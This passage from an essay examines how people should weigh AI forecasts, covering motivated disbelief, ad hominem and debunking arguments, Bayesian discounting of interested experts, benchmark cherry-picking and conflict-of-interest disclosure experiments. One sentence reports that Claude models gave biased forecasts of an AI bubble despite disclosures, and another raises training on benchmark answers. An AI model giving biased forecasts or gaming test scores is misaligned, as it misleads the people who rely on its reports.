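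Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs or more supportive of the policies. The three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but only the most distant forecast significantly increased worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang called people's beliefs about automation "stubborn".

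People might ignore a forecast because they dislike it, or because they do not trust it. Take someone who expects machines to take over their job in 2045, and who gives a short text about unnamed experts a weight of 5%. After reading the forecast for 2026, this person's new estimate is

0.95 × 2045 + 0.05 × 2026 ≈ 2044

This person has no wish to avoid the truth, but a survey could easily miss a one-year change. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have had more effect because it seemed more credible, but they did not test this. A distant date may also be less frightening, and so easier to accept.

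Researchers could separate denial from distrust by adapting the test from *The Fake News Effect*. They would give some people an alarming forecast and others a reassuring one from the same experts, then check whether people trust the reassuring one more. They could also compare workers with retired people, who have no job to lose. If retired people ignored the alarming forecasts as much as workers did, fear of unemployment would be an unlikely explanation.

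### Threats to skill and identity

People may also resist evidence about AI to protect their pride. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence could threaten people's self-worth, and that people who feel secure about themselves may be more willing to hear about it. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Mark Peecher and three colleagues tested a similar idea on experienced auditors in the Netherlands.

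*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes an experiment in which auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, then worked through an audit case that included good advice based heavily on AI. A second experiment added a group who wrote about their journey to work. Moone reported that auditors who had written about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely, while those who had written about their strengths relied on it more.

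This experiment is some of the best evidence of motivated disbelief in AI, because the researchers changed how auditors felt about themselves without changing the advice. Reminding auditors of their weaknesses should make them more open to advice, so the finding that it made them less open suggests defensiveness. The researchers had expected the main obstacle to be doubts about how AI reaches its answers, but in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) they proposed a threat to professional identity instead. A further experiment with bad advice would show whether writing about their strengths makes auditors more objective or only more trusting.

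*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) summarises ten studies of people who think AI can gain only at humanity's expense. They saw AI as a greater threat to human identity than others did, and one of their responses was to deny its competence. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and weaker for dangerous tasks, which people may be glad to hand over. Ignorance does not easily explain this pattern, because an impartial judge should rate AI more highly when it performs better.

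Other experiments are weaker evidence of whether people underestimate AI. *Defending humankind*, by Millet, Buehler and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 1,708 people took part. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. But someone can think that a machine paints well and still prefer art that took human effort.

People can also respond to AI's progress by changing what they consider important. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro had about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees. Those who read about AI rated traits such as morality and personality as more essential to being human, according to Stanford GSB. A sceptic could do something similar with AGI by adding a new requirement each time AI meets the old ones. But the sceptic may have a good reason to do so. If a machine passes a test but still fails at ordinary work,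 the test may have been too easy.

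## When a speaker's motive is a reason to doubt the claim

Enthusiasts, sceptics and people who warn of danger may all gain something from their views of AI, so a listener who ignored everyone with a motive would have few informed people left to hear from. How much a motive should count against a claim depends largely on what the speaker wants others to take on trust.

### Testimony and argument

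Speakers give testimony when they want others to believe something because they said it. Amodei called his forecast of one to three years a hunch, which Patel had no way to check, so its value depended on Amodei's judgement and honesty. An argument offers reasons that listeners can examine. For example, if an executive extends a trend in published test scores to 2030, anyone can look up the scores and question the extension.

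The philosopher Scott Aikin (2025) explains in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that people who rely on testimony need the speaker to be competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt the speaker's fairness and to look for confirmation elsewhere. It does not make the claim false. It also does not weaken an argument whose reasons are all available, because a valid argument stays valid whoever makes it.

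Most arguments about AI contain some testimony. Suppose a chief executive argues that AI will soon do most office work because the technology improves every year and the company's trials with customers have gone well. Outsiders can check the first premise, but only the company knows how many trials failed. Bondy (2016) argues in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* that in such cases, when listeners know the speaker has a vested interest and have no other information about a premise, they can reasonably decline to accept it.

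A motive can also matter when the speaker provides data. Further information can overturn most arguments about the future, and listeners depend on the speaker to mention it. In Aikin's example, young adults carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, but much less so if they are also wearing visitor badges. Similarly, an executive who shows a rising curve of AI performance may have left out the tests on which progress stalled.

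Bondy doubts that facts about a speaker are ever a good reason to question whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. Aikin thinks they can be if the reasoning is too complicated for the listener to follow, since technical language may hide a gap. Aikin's view suits claims about AI better, because few people can check every step of a technical forecast.

### From fallacy to fair warning

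An appeal to motive rejects a claim by pointing to the speaker's interest in it instead of to the evidence. Logicians treat it as a kind of circumstantial ad hominem, an argument that cites a person's situation rather than insulting their character. Textbooks have traditionally called all such arguments fallacies. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem*, for example, argues that a conflict of interest may lead a person to make a bad decision, but that it is a distraction when we are the ones deciding whether to accept that person's argument.

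David Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that people who allege bias are usually giving a warning, not claiming to have proved anyone wrong. He also traces how the meaning of "ad hominem" changed. For most of its history, the phrase meant drawing consequences from what an opponent had already accepted, which is how John Locke used it in 1689. Textbook writers began to use it for personal attacks, and to condemn them as fallacies, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

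In one of Hitchcock's examples, a climate scientist claimed on a slide that people "with much to lose" backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist first said that the critics were not motivated by an interest in the truth. Hitchcock then suggested that the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the scientist replied "Exactly!" People may retreat from an accusation to a warning when someone questions them.

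Many philosophers now accept that some ad hominem reasoning is sound. Douglas Walton, who wrote widely on fallacies, thought that ad hominem attacks were usually fallacious but could be legitimate if they were related to the point at issue, according to Scientific American. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) describes attacks that go further than a warning and claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view at all. One example would be a rule that nobody with AI shares may forecast AI, which would exclude many of the people who have used the newest systems.

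The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of thinking a belief must be false or unjustified because of where it came from. Srinivasan (2015) points out in *The Archimedean Urge* that all our beliefs depend partly on accidents of birth and education. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France would not believe it if nobody had taught them, but they still know it.

The writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for a version of this mistake, in an essay that the Lewis website Lewisiana dates to 1941. A Bulverist assumes an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining what made them so foolish. Lewis thought people should show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the man's sums rather than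 study his psychology.

Lewis's advice works well for claims about bank balances and about what AI can do today. It is harder to follow for a forecast of AGI by 2035, because nobody can yet show whether the forecast is wrong. Listeners still have to decide how much to believe it, and the speaker's motive can help them decide.

### How much a motive weakens testimony

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference a motive should make. Suppose a listener thinks that some claim about AI has a 30% chance of being true. A neutral expert would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the expert endorses it, the listener's new probability should be

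(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

Now suppose that the expert owns shares in an AI company, and would endorse the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The table adds what happens if the expert denies the claim, assuming that experts always either endorse or deny it.

| Expert | Belief before | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after a denial |
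|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| Interested | 30% | 34% | 10% |

The interested expert's endorsement is very weak evidence, but it still slightly raises the probability that the claim is true. Treating the motive as evidence against the claim makes sense only if the expert is more likely to endorse the claim when it is false than when it is true. For example, a company might boast about AGI mainly when it has no good product to show. If it endorsed the claim 80% of the time when the claim was false and 50% of the time when it was true, its endorsement should lower a listener's belief from about 30% to 21%.

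A denial from the expert with a stake in the claim is much more informative than an endorsement, and lowers the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 10%. In January 2025, Hassabis said that no laboratory would reach AGI that year. His statement therefore deserved more weight than a prediction of success would have, although he may also have wanted to play down his rivals' claims.

In this example, the neutral expert's denial is stronger evidence than the interested expert's and lowers the probability to 5%, although people sometimes assume that an admission against the speaker's interest is better evidence than anything a neutral person says. The interested expert's denial is weaker because they would deny a true claim 5% of the time and a false one only 20% of the time. If they would deny a true claim only 1% of the time, their denial would lower the probability to about 2%.

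Repeated endorsements from experts with a stake in a claim provide less evidence than they seem to. Nine such endorsements would provide only as much evidence as one from a neutral expert, even if all nine experts reached their opinions independently. Executives who read the same forecasts and want the same outcome are not independent, so nine endorsements from them would provide even less.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the interested expert would endorse a false claim. If that rate were 40% instead of 80%, an endorsement would raise the listener's belief to 50%. A very high rate is realistic for some speakers, including Nate's founder if the prosecutors' allegations are true. But the experiments with small financial stakes found weak or inconsistent effects on sincere beliefs, and people tend to overestimate how much money motivates others.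 A listener who guesses the rate will therefore often discount the testimony too much.

In experiments, people adjust their beliefs roughly as this approach recommends. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on arguments that reject an idea because Hitler supported it. People's ratings of these arguments depended on the factors that matter in a Bayesian calculation. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) tested a rival theory, in which people treat a personal attack as a breach of the rules of discussion, so it should not change their beliefs. Instead, people were very sensitive to whether the attack was relevant. But people who are sensitive to relevance may still discount a claim by the wrong amount.

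### When someone believes a claim because it pays

The same reasoning applies to people who wonder about their own beliefs. Suppose that an engineer at an AI company expects AGI by 2030, and learns that owning shares may have shaped this expectation. A critic could use what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining how it arose. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the standard form of the argument, which for the engineer would be:

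1. The engineer's wish for the shares to rise would have produced this belief whether or not AGI was coming by 2030.
2. People who learn that they would hold a belief whether or not it was true should abandon it.
3. The engineer should therefore abandon the belief.

If this argument succeeds, the engineer's confidence is not evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030, but AGI may still arrive by then. According to *Debunking Debunking* (2023), a justification fails, roughly, when it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In the earlier example, an expert who would endorse the claim 95% of the time whether or not it was true would leave the listener's probability at 30%. Similarly, the engineer should return to whatever probability the remaining evidence supports, high or low.

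The critic also has to show that the engineer has no other good reason for the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the causes of a belief from its grounds, the reasons that might justify it, and notes that something can be both. For example, White's memory that a friend's baby is named Owen both causes and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. Owning shares may likewise lead an engineer to read research papers that give good grounds for expecting AGI.

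The first premise of the debunking argument therefore requires that the person would have been just as optimistic if AGI were not coming. Showing that they would be less optimistic without the shares is not enough. The premise is false of an engineer who learned about AI because of the shares but would have changed their mind if the research had been discouraging.

Srinivasan shows that the second premise is also open to dispute. Most people believe that they are not brains in vats being fed illusions, and they would believe this even if they were. If a belief were undermined whenever people would hold it even if it were false, they would know very little. In a later paper, *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan doubts that exposing a belief's origins undermines its justification as easily as many people suppose.

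*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) proposes a more limited rule, that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. In Vavova's example, volunteers read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. They then learn that half of them had first watched a video with hidden images that biased how they read the data. Each volunteer has a 50% chance of having been in the biased half, and so should be less confident. They cannot reassure themselves by rereading the data, because the video may have affected how they read it.

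The remark that the engineer "might be biased" does not meet this standard, because it is true of anyone, but evidence that similar shareholdings usually distort similar forecasts would meet it. Suppose the engineer is 80% confident of AGI by 2030, and comes to think there is an even chance that owning the shares raised this figure from 60%. Averaging the two figures gives a rough correction to 70%. To avoid the correction, the engineer would need independent evidence, such as a record of having made the same forecast before owning any shares.

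According to Vavova, White thinks that what should trouble people in such cases is disagreement with others. One example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and noticed that his contemporaries at Harvard had heard the same arguments about a question in the philosophy of language and reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that a bias can be just as serious when nobody disagrees. If every AI expert owned AI shares and expected AGI soon, their agreement would not show that the shares had no effect on their forecasts.

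### The critic's beliefs have causes too

Chronicles magazine recounts that Lewis asked Freudians and Marxists how they escaped the distortions they saw in everyone else's thinking. AI enthusiasts can ask their critics the same question, because LeCun and other prominent sceptics also have something to lose.

Srinivasan makes a similar point about philosophers who say that we should distrust philosophical judgements because they vary between cultures. These philosophers have to rely on their own judgements about evidence and knowledge to reach this conclusion, and those judgements may vary between cultures too. But Srinivasan thinks the problem remains, because the conclusion may still be true even if the argument undermines the judgements it relies on.

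A critic's bias does not restore an executive's credibility. If LeCun and Amodei both had strong motives, listeners should give less weight to the testimony of both and more to evidence that does not depend on either. Arguing that nobody with an interest in AI can judge it would disqualify most of the critics as well. A critic can avoid this by making a narrower claim, such as "This company has announced breakthroughs before that it couldn't demonstrate," which applies only to companies with that record.

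People tend to apply such criticisms unevenly. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that we often reject what others tell us by attributing biases to them. Aikin compares this to a rough match between rivals, in which each side's supporters see more fouls by the other team. Someone who distrusts Amodei because of his shares can test their consistency by asking how much they discount the claims of a sceptic who has a company to promote.

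Personal attacks can also harden opinions. Aikin describes an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some with hostile comments below it. People who already had an opinion became more extreme after seeing the comments. Aikin therefore recommends avoiding arguments about the speaker, even relevant ones, when other evidence is available.

### A secret result, a test score and a proof

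Claims about AI vary widely in how much other evidence is available. When Altman said that OpenAI had better models than it could offer the public, outsiders had almost no evidence except his word. Since they could not use the models and OpenAI had a commercial motive, his statement alone should change their minds only a little.

A company can make a claim about an unreleased model more credible by letting outside experts test the model in confidence. Listeners then rely on the experts' word, so it matters who chose and paid them. If the company has often hinted at unreleased abilities, researchers can also check how many of them appeared when the models came out. That record would be a better guide to how readily the company makes false claims than the value of its shares.

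A published benchmark score is easier to check, because other people can run the same test once they have access to the model. The speaker's motive still matters for what the company chose to publish. Suppose that a model is no better than its rival, and its maker compares the two on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant lead by luck. The chance of at least one such lead is

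1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A company that ran 20 tests could publish only the most favorable result. The number would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong impression. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask how many tests the company ran and who chose them.

A speaker's motive is also a reason to ask who had seen the benchmark questions. Outsiders can examine public questions, but a developer may have trained its model on the answers. Keeping the questions secret makes this less likely, but readers then have to trust whoever keeps them, as they did with FrontierMath.

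A speaker's motive is the weakest reason to doubt a claim when the claim has a computer-checked proof. A program confirmed that each step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed from the previous ones. OpenAI stood to gain from the announcement, but this doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the statement in the program's language matches the problem people care about, and they can do so without trusting OpenAI.

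The proof establishes the theorem, but not everything else OpenAI might want people to conclude from it. Readers still depend largely on the company's account of how many agents worked on it, how long they took and how much help people gave them. An executive who cites the theorem as a sign that AGI is near is making an informal argument, which may be weak even though the theorem is certain.

Long-range forecasts are more like the secret result than the proof. Listeners can examine the trends and assumptions behind them, but the final probability usually depends on the forecaster's judgement of how to weigh them.

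### How disclosure can backfire

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that listeners can allow for it. But listeners rarely learn from a disclosure how much the conflict has affected the advice. For example, they learn that the expert owns shares, but not that the expert would endorse a false claim 80% of the time. A listener who guesses that this rate is 50% would give the claim a 45% chance of being true after an endorsement, when the correct figure is 34%.

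Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can also change the advice itself. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars, each seen for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggest a value. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator's answer was too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some estimators and not to others.

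Cain reports the results for 147 students in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
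| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators may have discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average answer was almost exactly right, because the inflated advice offset students' tendency to underestimate the coins. But individual answers varied more, and the typical error was larger. Estimators also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

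Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their suggestions to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The same team examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The advisers' private estimates were also slightly higher when the advisers gained from high answers. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if some advisers had come to believe their own exaggerations.

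One objection is that the estimators knew too little about the jars to protect themselves from biased advice. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people gave or received advice about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The estimators had detailed information about each house and dealt with the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose it $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but the advisers again exaggerated more.

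People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the suggestion. A reader who dismisses an executive's forecast of AGI by 2027 might still give an earlier date than they would have without seeing it.

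Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, disclosure should help more against strategic exaggeration than against motivated reasoning, because a sincere adviser gives listeners fewer signs that anything is wrong. The Claude models' forecasts of an AI bubble were biased even though they often came with a disclosure.

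The coin and house experiments may not apply directly to AI executives. Most people who hear Amodei speak already know he runs an AI company, so a formal disclosure would tell them little and probably not change what he says. Disclosure is more useful when the stake is hidden, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was at first. But Cain also warns that disclosure rules can encourage people to arrange their affairs so the rules don't apply to them.

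Listeners don't have to work out how much to discount advice if advisers are rewarded for accuracy. When advisers in the coin experiment earned more for accuracy, their suggestions were on average within a dollar of their private estimates. LEAP's rewards for accurate forecasts create a similar incentive.
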